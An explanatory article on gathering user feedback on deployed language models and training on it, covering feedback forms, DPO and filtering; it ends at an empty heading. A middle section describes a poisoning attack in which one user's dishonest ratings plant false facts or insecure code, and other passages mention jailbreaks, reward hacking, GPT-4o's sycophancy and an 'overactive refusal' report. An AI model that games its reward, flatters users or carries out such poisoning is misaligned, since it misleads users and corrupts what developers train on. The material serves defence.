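# Using detailed user feedback to improve deployed language models

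## What user feedback is and how it can change a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting at each step what should come next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and finally puts it in a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The people who use that product run into faults that the developer's tests missed. User feedback is the information they give the developer, intentionally or not, about the model's answers. By 2019, researchers had already built chatbots that kept learning from users' comments after deployment. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is still one of the most common ways to collect feedback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

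A click on one of those buttons gives a response a binary rating. Detailed feedback is any user assessment that contains more information than a binary rating, such as a fault category, scores on several qualities, a marked passage, a comment, a correction or an edit.

### What a developer learns from one faulty answer

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant how to delete inactive accounts from a database, and the assistant recommends `DELETE FROM users`. The command runs, but it deletes every account. The correct command ends with `WHERE status = 'inactive'`.

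The developer learns from a thumbs-down that something displeased the user. The command may be wrong, or the answer may have been too long or too slow. If the user picks "incomplete" from a menu of faults, the developer can rule out most of these explanations and count the case with similar ones. If the user marks the line with the command, the developer knows where to look but not what is wrong there. A comment such as "this deletes everyone" supplies the reason. A corrected command supplies the answer itself, but writing one takes the user the most work and requires knowing the database language.

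*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) gives some grounds for asking users why they are dissatisfied rather than having another model guess. It compared an automatic evaluator's explanations with the fault categories that users had picked. The evaluator often detected dissatisfaction, but it tended to give "insufficient detail" as the reason, even where the user's main complaint was that the answer had not done what they asked.

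In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the source of the database example, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) directly measured how much the extra information helps. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each answer: a dropped detail, a swapped name, a reversed cause and effect, or a flipped logical condition. The model that planted the errors also wrote three messages a user might send about each one, two of them vaguer than the third. Then this large model and a small one tried to improve the faulty answers with or without such a message. The researchers tried the two vaguer messages on a smaller sample.

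| What the model was given | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "The answer is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told only that the answer was wrong produced roughly a third of the gain that full instructions did. But the messages were artificial, and their author knew exactly where the error was. Real users are vaguer and sometimes mistaken. In real conversations, users' follow-up messages raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable than the ones in the table, because human checkers agreed with the automatic grader much less often on real conversations.

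### Explicit and implicit feedback

The thumbs-down, the category, the marked line, the comment and the correction are explicit feedback when the user gives them on purpose, through a control meant for feedback. Most people rarely use such controls and just write another message. That message is often implicit feedback, which is evidence of how satisfied the user is that a developer infers from what the user writes or does next, without having asked.

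Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort such messages into praise and four kinds of complaint. Our database user might rephrase the request ("delete only the accounts marked inactive"), object without suggesting a fix ("that's wrong"), suggest a fix ("you need a WHERE clause"), or ask for missing information ("which accounts does this remove?"). Actions can also be feedback, and Lambert's examples include generating the answer again and closing the tab. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, where people looked. Adding this data raised a model's accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64%.

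Whether feedback is explicit is independent of how detailed it is. "You need a WHERE clause" is implicit feedback that identifies exactly what to change, while a thumbs-down is explicit but gives almost no information. Papers also use the terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit" for the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot, but a heart is explicit under the definition above because the user presses a button made for giving feedback.

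### Users and paid annotators

Much of what developers call human feedback comes from paid annotators, not users. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, its 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT inherited. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI trained these annotators, gave them detailed written instructions and had them assess answers to prompts that customers had written. Collecting such feedback has since become an industry. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around 500,000 dollars and delivering data in weekly batches over about six weeks.

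For an annotator, the database question is one item in a queue. They have no accounts to lose, will not run the command, and judge the answer by set guidelines. The user has a real table and finds out what the command does to it. But nobody has told the user what a good answer should look like, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently. Han and colleagues see the annotators' guidelines as the problem, because a model trained on them learns what researchers decided people should want. Lambert relays a concern from the AI researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answer, since people may favor answers that agree with them. A developer can assign the two roles to different annotators, but a user always fills both.

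Much of the research evidence on detailed feedback comes from paid annotators rather than users. For example, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers marked the faulty parts of each answer, labelled the type of error and wrote a corrected version. They spent about six minutes on each question and earned about 16.50 dollars an hour. They rarely agreed on exactly where a faulty passage began and ended, but they agreed more on specific faults than on which of two whole answers was better. This is good evidence that careful detailed feedback is worth having, but weak evidence that an unpaid user with a broken database will provide it. The mouse and gaze recordings also came from paid workers, 59 in total.

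### Four uses of feedback

The mildest use of feedback is diagnosis, in which the developer reads and counts the complaints and looks for patterns, such as repeated "incomplete" labels on database answers. The model doesn't change until a person decides what to do, so diagnosis can still work with a fair amount of bad feedback.

Feedback can also correct a single answer. The model receives its response together with the complaint and writes a new version, as in the experiment with planted errors. The user gets a safe command, but the model itself doesn't change, so the next person who asks the same question may well get the dangerous one.

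To help that next person, a developer can store the lesson as an instruction, such as "when you write a deletion command, state which rows it affects", and place it at the start of later conversations. For example, *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling text with language models, lets users describe a recurring error in their own words, turns the description into a proposed prompt change, and has users review the change before they apply it. Prompt changes are fast. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited ChatGPT's standing instructions on a Sunday night to tone down a flattering version of its GPT-4o model, while restoring the previous version took about another day. Anyone can read and delete a stored instruction, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

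Finally, developers can train the model on feedback. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so it can affect every user and every topic. This use of feedback is also the hardest to inspect or undo.

### How feedback becomes training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$ and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. The corrected database command can be used as $y$, but a thumbs-down can't be used this way because it doesn't supply a good answer.

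Other methods learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as better. Here the corrected command would be the chosen response $y_c$ and the original the rejected response $y_r$. From many such pairs a developer can train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts how people would rate it. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of someone preferring $y_c$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

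$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. A reward model can also learn from single responses. Han and colleagues trained one to predict whether each response would receive a heart.

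Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

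The first term is the average reward. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's current answers. An answer that is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model contributes about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most implementations still use the penalty in 2026.

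The main contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was a way to do without the separate reward model. They began with a known result. The policy that best solves the problem above takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

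The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. With $\rho(y)$ standing for the ratio of the answer's probability now to its probability under the starting model, the loss is:

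$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

- $\rho(y_c)$ is how many times as probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and $\rho(y_r)$ is the same for the rejected answer.
- The logarithm and $\beta$ turn each ratio into a score, which plays the part of the reward.
- The subtraction gives the chosen answer's lead, and $\sigma$ converts that lead into the probability of the choice the person made.
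- The minus sign and outer logarithm make the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs.

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the lead is zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the safe command and halves the probability of the dangerous one, the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates.

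DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. Lambert notes that both probabilities can fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and it isn't clear which other answers become more likely as a result. Standard DPO also doesn't distinguish serious faults from minor ones, such as a wiped database from a clumsy sentence. The loss uses only the two texts and a record of which one was preferred, so the user's explanation has no effect unless it shaped the texts themselves.

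### Three questions to ask of any signal

All these methods push a model toward whatever the feedback measures, which may not be what the developer intended. Before training on feedback, a developer should ask who gives it, what it measures, and what happens when a model is optimized for it.

Training on user feedback can make a model worse. Liu and colleagues examined conversations from a site for comparing models and found that prompts that drew praise were of lower quality than average. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the users were praising it for giving in. A developer who took that praise as a sign of good answers would be training the model to comply with harmful requests. Other feedback is sincere but reflects one user's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should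 be vegan. That preference is useful to remember for this user, but it shouldn't change the recipes the model gives everyone else.

The third question is separate because a signal can stop being informative once a model trains on it. OpenAI still maintains that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", even though it believes that training on thumbs data probably added to GPT-4o's sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that measured this effect. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. Both scores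 rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for optimization stopped carrying over to the other.

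## Collecting detailed feedback from forms, edits and conversations

Explicit feedback is scarcer than implicit feedback, but the developer knows which response it concerns and that the user meant to judge it.

### Early chatbots that asked what went wrong

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk chatbot that asked for corrections during conversations. After each user message, it estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate fell below 0.5, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It saved the reply as training data and asked the user for a new topic.

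The estimate relied on the user's reaction because a chatbot that converses badly is also bad at noticing its own mistakes. A user message like "What are you talking about?" is much better evidence of a mistake, and using these reactions clearly outperformed using the chatbot's own uncertainty.

In a sample of 200 replies to the question, 53% were lines the chatbot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% contained a usable line inside a suggestion, 14.5% were instructions ("answer the question about having children!") and 8% offered several options. So an open question usually produced a correction without a form. But the users were crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, and thinking of a better line of small talk is much easier than correcting a database command.

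In August 2022, Meta opened a public website for its chatbot BlenderBot 3, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each of the bot's messages. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a thumbs-down opened a menu with five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or ads, and other. The user could then explain the problem in their own words.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 227,000 of these conversations. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. That rate is still much higher than for Meta's later chatbot, whose users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its answers. The difference may be because people who visit a research demonstration expect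 to help with the research.

The researchers also had crowdworkers judge about 16,000 of the bot's messages, with three people voting on each one.

| User's reaction to the message | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

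The reliability of the feedback depended heavily on which option the user chose from the menu. "Off topic" was a fairly dependable sign of a bad message, while "other" gave the developer little information. More than half of the messages that users called nonsensical looked fine to crowdworkers. Some of those users may have clicked carelessly, but others knew what they had been trying to say, which the crowdworkers didn't know. Agreement between users and crowdworkers also varies by sample. In an earlier check, *BlenderBot 3* reported that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

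### The forms in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The best-known assistants still use roughly the same sequence of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a list of reasons and a text box. Interface designers now treat it as a standard pattern, and Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback* guidelines recommend it.

In ChatGPT, a user taps thumbs-down and then "Select an issue". OpenAI says that one of the choices, "Safety or Legal concern", leads to further prompts. In Claude, thumbs-down opens a window with a list of issue types and a field for saying what was unsatisfying, as Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai* shows. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus describes choosing "overactive refusal" from the list after Claude turned down a request. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes instructions from 2025 for Claude to tell dissatisfied users about the thumbs-down button.

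Gemini users can rate a response with buttons labelled "Good response" and "Bad response". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that they can then select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment and attach the files they uploaded. They must be signed in. People with school accounts, and those whose work accounts include Gemini Advanced, can rate a response but can't add a comment or attachment.

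None of these instructions mention a way to mark the faulty passage or a separate field for a corrected answer. Users can describe the passage or write a correction in the comment box, but the developer then has to work out which part of the response they meant.

Clicking any of these buttons usually sends the conversation along with the rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Google keeps feedback and the attached conversations for up to three years and has specially trained teams review them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating lets the company train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training.

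A complaint is much easier to interpret alongside the conversation, but developers can also collect feedback without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" and offers a rating from 1 to 3. Anthropic records only the rating and cannot train models on it. Users who want to report a specific problem can type `/bug`, which sends the full conversation, including code. Anthropic can detect a drop in satisfaction from the ratings, but it needs the bug reports to find out why.

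### Why most users say so little

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research, and five had little experience with such tasks. The interviews were mostly about corrections within a conversation, but several of the reasons for participants' behavior also apply to feedback forms.

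Some of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Experienced users often had trouble putting the fault into words. One knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives", and others resorted to requests like "Improve the flow". Many repeated the request, opened a new chat or tried another model. Several finished the job themselves because that was faster. One said they probably wouldn't try a kind of task again if it had once taken seven prompts to get right.

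The researchers grouped these problems into four barriers. The first is common ground, where the model loses track of the goal and the user starts over. The second is verifiability, where the user can't easily check the answer. The third is communication, where the user struggles to explain the fault and the model doesn't ask. The fourth is informativeness, where the user gives too little detail, as in "try again". Verifiability matters most for a developer who reads silence as satisfaction, because participants in a hurry skimmed the output or pasted it without checking and so had no fault to report.

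A correction in the chat may bring a better answer right away, whereas a form mostly helps future users. Liu and colleagues note that asking for feedback can disrupt the conversation. Privacy concerns also deter some people from giving feedback. One user explains in *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole* that they pay extra for an OpenAI business account and never use the thumbs buttons, because a rating releases the whole conversation. This is only one person's choice, but it is a reasonable response to OpenAI's rule.

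Sometimes an employer decides whether users can give feedback. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* explains that administrators can switch off the rating buttons. OpenAI leaves feedback from its Playground, a page where developers try out models, off by default for every organization. Complaint counts therefore underrepresent some businesses unless the developer corrects for unequal rating rates.

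### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it reveals | Cost to the user | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault menu | The type of fault, ready to count | One or two clicks | The right label may be missing or cover two faults |
| Separate quality scores | Trade-offs, such as a clear answer that is wrong | Several judgments per answer | Users may score accuracy by how confident the answer sounds |
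| Marked passage | Where the fault is | Rereading and selecting text | An omission has no text to mark |
| Free comment | The reason, including faults nobody expected | Finding the words and typing them | Comments are often vague, and only some users write them |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers to one prompt is better | Reading both answers | Both may be wrong, or nearly the same |
| User edit | The exact change the user made | Little, if they would edit anyway | The change may reflect taste or a new plan |
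| Follow-up message | Often the fault and the fix together | Little, if they would reply anyway | It may be a new request |

The usefulness of a feedback menu depends on its labels. BlenderBot's "Nonsensical / Incorrect" label combined gibberish with plausible falsehoods, which need different fixes. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has a *Report Feedback* form that separates incoherent answers from incorrect ones. The form also has labels for billing and technical errors, which keep complaints about the service separate from feedback about the model.

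Marking passages and writing comments takes more work, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether a better interface would get people to do it. Twenty volunteers each completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, one with ChatGPT and one with a system called FeedbackGPT. FeedbackGPT let them highlight text in green or red, attach comments, open a side panel with clarifying questions from the model, and compare two versions of an answer.

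With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%. Messages also grew from 242 to 585 characters on average, though some of that growth may be highlighted text that the system added to them. The feedback didn't become significantly clearer, and participants still wrote things like "Need one more version". They rated their productivity almost the same with both systems, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Sharma and colleagues tested all the features together, so it's unclear how much the highlighting contributed.

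A side-by-side choice requires no explanation and directly produces a preference pair. In AI Studio, Google's site for developers, users occasionally see two responses and pick one. ChatGPT does something similar, and users have described problems with it on OpenAI's forum. In *Stupid Feature*, a user reports receiving two answers that differed only in a capital letter and, at other times, having to choose between two wrong ones. Another, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, had to scroll sideways on a tablet to read either answer. A third, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, deletes the chat whenever asked to choose. We can't tell from these posts how common such cases are, but a forced choice between two dangerous database commands would still be recorded as a preference for one of them. Buttons for "both are bad" and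 "no real difference" would prevent that with little effort.

Even a sincere choice doesn't show why the person made it. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI had people write and rate the criteria behind their preferences for each prompt. One version of the dataset keeps all the criteria, including conflicting ones, and the other keeps four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. Writing and rating criteria suits a paid survey better than a chat window, where most users will probably answer no more than a single optional "why?"

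Edits are attractive because many users make them anyway. If someone adds a missing `WHERE` clause to a generated SQL command before running it, the developer gets the original, the correction and the exact location of the fault. Several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed fix answers by hand, but the developer doesn't see those edits if they make them outside the product. An edit can also mix a correction with a change of tone and a new idea from the user.

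Accepting a suggestion without editing it is weaker evidence, because the user may not have considered it carefully. Cohere's *Sending Feedback* shows how a writing application can record that a user accepted one suggested text over another. Anthropic tells companies how many lines of Claude Code's output their programmers accept and how often they accept its suggestions. But one of Sharma and colleagues' participants admitted to pasting in output without thinking about it when short of time.

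### Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

Follow-up messages are by far the largest source of detailed feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, developed a way to find it automatically. They first read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback. They sorted the 101 cases they found into the five categories that Liu and colleagues later adopted. In the examples here, the user asked for a summary of at most 100 words.

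| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Summarize the report in under 100 words." | 37 |
| Point out the error and correct it | "No, I wanted 100 words, not a full page." | 18 |
| Point out the error only | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Is that figure for the whole year?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you, that's perfect." | 9 |

Users had more reason to complain than to praise, since only a complaint might get them a better answer. They also gave more feedback than earlier users had. In 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot, other researchers had found only 11 cases of negative feedback, although the bot made 48 errors.

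To extract feedback at scale, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open model, the definitions of the five feedback categories and a whole conversation. They asked it to copy out any text that contained feedback and name its category. A script then discarded any result whose text didn't appear in a user's message or whose category wasn't on the list. This check removes quotations the model invented, but it can't detect when the model has misread a real one.

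On the hand-labelled conversations, the method returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision). It found about 58% of the real cases (recall). Only 38 of the correct passages also had the right category. The scoring was strict, since a passage had to lie within the one the human had marked and cover at least half of it, and the researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable.

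They then ran the method on the full collection, where about 334,000 conversations were long enough to contain feedback. It extracted 173,859 samples from 115,312 of them. If the precision was the same there, about 75,000 of the samples match what a careful reader would have marked. Fine-tuning on positive samples improved three small models in a human comparison, though they were compared only with versions that had no conversational training.

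Liu and colleagues made the test harder by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The 2024 prompt, run on GPT-4o-mini, labelled 22% of messages correctly. Their own prompt, which included worked examples, labelled 49% correctly but found only 36% of the feedback. Newer models may well do better, but the messages are hard for people to label too. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact category was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

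Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. It classified 27.1% of messages as opening requests, 40.4% as new requests, 26.5% as retries with feedback, 4.8% as retries that repeated the prompt and added nothing, and 1.25% as praise. Retries with feedback made up more than a third of messages other than opening requests, and averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

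By contrast, Sharma and colleagues cite a count from WildFeedback, another dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 3.89% of conversations contained feedback. The different units of the two figures can't explain such a gap. Jin and colleagues count a message as a retry with feedback if it refines the original prompt or adds a clarification, whether or not the user was unhappy with the answer.

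### New wishes that look like complaints

The broad definition matters most in long conversations. After the fifth turn, Jin and colleagues classed 83% of user messages as retries with feedback. Liu and colleagues did the same for 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn on in their WildChat sample. The model is unlikely to have failed almost every time. People who write a story or a program with a chatbot ask for one change after another, and many discover what they want only when they see a draft.

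Suppose an assistant gives the correct command for deleting inactive accounts, and the user replies, "Only the ones older than a year." The assistant did everything the user had asked, so the reply adds a requirement, though it is worded like a correction. If the user had mentioned the one-year limit at the start, the same reply would be a complaint. A useful test is whether a careful expert, knowing only what the user had said before the assistant answered, would have answered differently. The developer needs the earlier conversation to apply this test.

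In one of the false alarms reported by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a general explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extraction method labelled this as a request for clarification, but the researchers read it as a new question. Training on that label would teach the model to avoid an explanation that may have been good.

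Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by using a second model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question or only to this user, as with the request for vegan pasta. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter. A human reviewer checked a sample of 165 decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

### What to record

A developer who saves only the complaint will have trouble using it a month later. This is a reasonable minimum to save for each piece of feedback, filled in for the database example.

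| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The request to delete inactive accounts, with the conversation before it |
| Response | The full answer, plus any alternative shown beside it |
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and its standing instructions |
| Domain | Coding, databases |
| Fault | "Incomplete", chosen by the user |
| Passage | `DELETE FROM users` |
| Correction | `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'` |
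| Later outcome | The user ran the corrected command and kept the result |

Software can fill in the first three fields without asking the user. OpenRouter's form attaches the response's ID automatically. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio lists the prompts, every response shown in a comparison, the vote, any fault categories and comments, and the model and its parameters. The record should also include the standing instructions, because the model's name may not be enough to reproduce what a user saw. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions in one night during the sycophancy episode.

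The developer can assign the domain afterwards. The fault, passage and correction will often be blank, and leaving them blank is better than letting a model fill them in without a label. If a model infers a fault from a follow-up message, the developer should label it as inferred and keep the user's own words, because a better classifier may later interpret them differently.

The outcome takes the longest to arrive and is the easiest to skip. For code, it might be whether the tests passed or whether the change stayed in the product. Anthropic's dashboards already track how much code companies write with Claude Code's help and then ship. For a legal or medical question, the developer may never learn the outcome. A known outcome can contradict the user's rating. For example, a user might give `DELETE FROM users` a thumbs-up for its brevity, then restore the table from a backup an hour later.

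## Filtering hostile, careless and private feedback

Some users give wrong feedback by honest mistake, such as praising a database command before discovering that it damaged a table. Others click at random, and a few try to teach the model something false. Before training on feedback, a developer can filter it in five steps: remove duplicates and feedback from automated accounts, limit how much any one user contributes, set aside feedback that reflects personal taste, check factual corrections, and take out private data. Every step also filters out some good feedback. Except for private data, it's safer to mark a record as unfit for training than to delete it, because the developer can still count it when looking for patterns.

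### How one user's ratings can change a model for everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can misuse rating buttons, even though users can't write the model's answers and everyone else's votes should outweigh one person's. The simulated attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false or harmful statement, then rates those answers up and the correct ones down. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may start to favor the statement when other people ask about the subject.

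The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. The researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples, which carried the attacker's dishonest ratings, with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They tried to plant facts about an imaginary animal called a wag, fake financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code that doesn't check whether it has connected to the real server. They then tested the model with two-option and open-ended questions.

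| What the attacker planted | Model picked it from two options | Model produced it when asked an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| Fake financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

On open questions, which are closer to real use, the attack worked only for code. Even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 didn't make the model state the false facts. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model stated them in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overriding facts it has learned.

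Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still picked the fake news 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract that shift. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who ran only that kind of test would miss the attack.

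These results come from small models and a training process with no filters. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, where the model picked the planted answer in 11% of two-option questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. The researchers call this comparable to the KTO results, but it is far below 65%. GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of attempts, so an attacker can get a strong model to write it, but the researchers didn't retrain a commercial model to test whether training on the statement would change it. The "one user" also has to submit a hundred or more ratings on one subject without the developer noticing.

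### Removing duplicates and automated accounts

An attacker who needs that many ratings can submit similar conversations repeatedly, or run a script across many accounts. The developer can look for repeated prompts, for ratings that arrive faster than anyone could read the answers, and for groups of new accounts that all rate the same subject. Matching identical text isn't enough, since Hillel and colleagues' attack worked at least as well when they varied the wording.

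Feedback from honest users can look automated. After a faulty update, hundreds of people may choose "incomplete" for the same kind of database answer within an hour, and the developer needs to know about all of them. Reports from one internet address may also come from different people in the same office. A reasonable compromise is to merge near-identical reports into one training example and keep a separate count of the accounts that sent them.

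### Limiting any one user's influence

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of training examples each user can contribute on any one subject, such as five. An attacker would then need 20 accounts to contribute 100 examples, which would make the attack easier to detect by searching for automated accounts. But the cap would also discard most reports from a programmer who finds 50 real bugs, so the developer might raise it for people whose earlier reports were correct.

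Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) looked for a way to tell helpful users from troublemakers. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they divided 200 chat messages with known safety labels among simulated users, about ten messages each. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled messages correctly as safe or unsafe. The other half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

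To find bad labels, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and looked for disagreements. They could then remove each message with a disputed label, remove everything from users with too many disputed labels, or combine the two. The table gives the error rate of a safety classifier trained on the remaining data.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls who give wrong labels | Half trolls who pass off unsafe messages as safe |
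|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combine both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove trolls' data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter did best. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples, so it also threw out a lot of good data. All three filters did worse than no filter against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize and label them all safe. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the classifier had little basis for detecting the false labels.

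The researchers also tested the idea on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public conversations. As before, considering a user's other messages made bad ones easier to find, though the test only covered what people wrote and didn't measure how honestly they rated the bot.

A filter based on disagreement with the model can also mistake experts for trolls. Someone who understands databases better than the model, for example, will often disagree with it. This problem matters more now that people use models for expert work. Reports with a known outcome, such as a bug that an engineer confirmed, are a better basis for trusting a user than agreement with the model.

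### Defences since 2022

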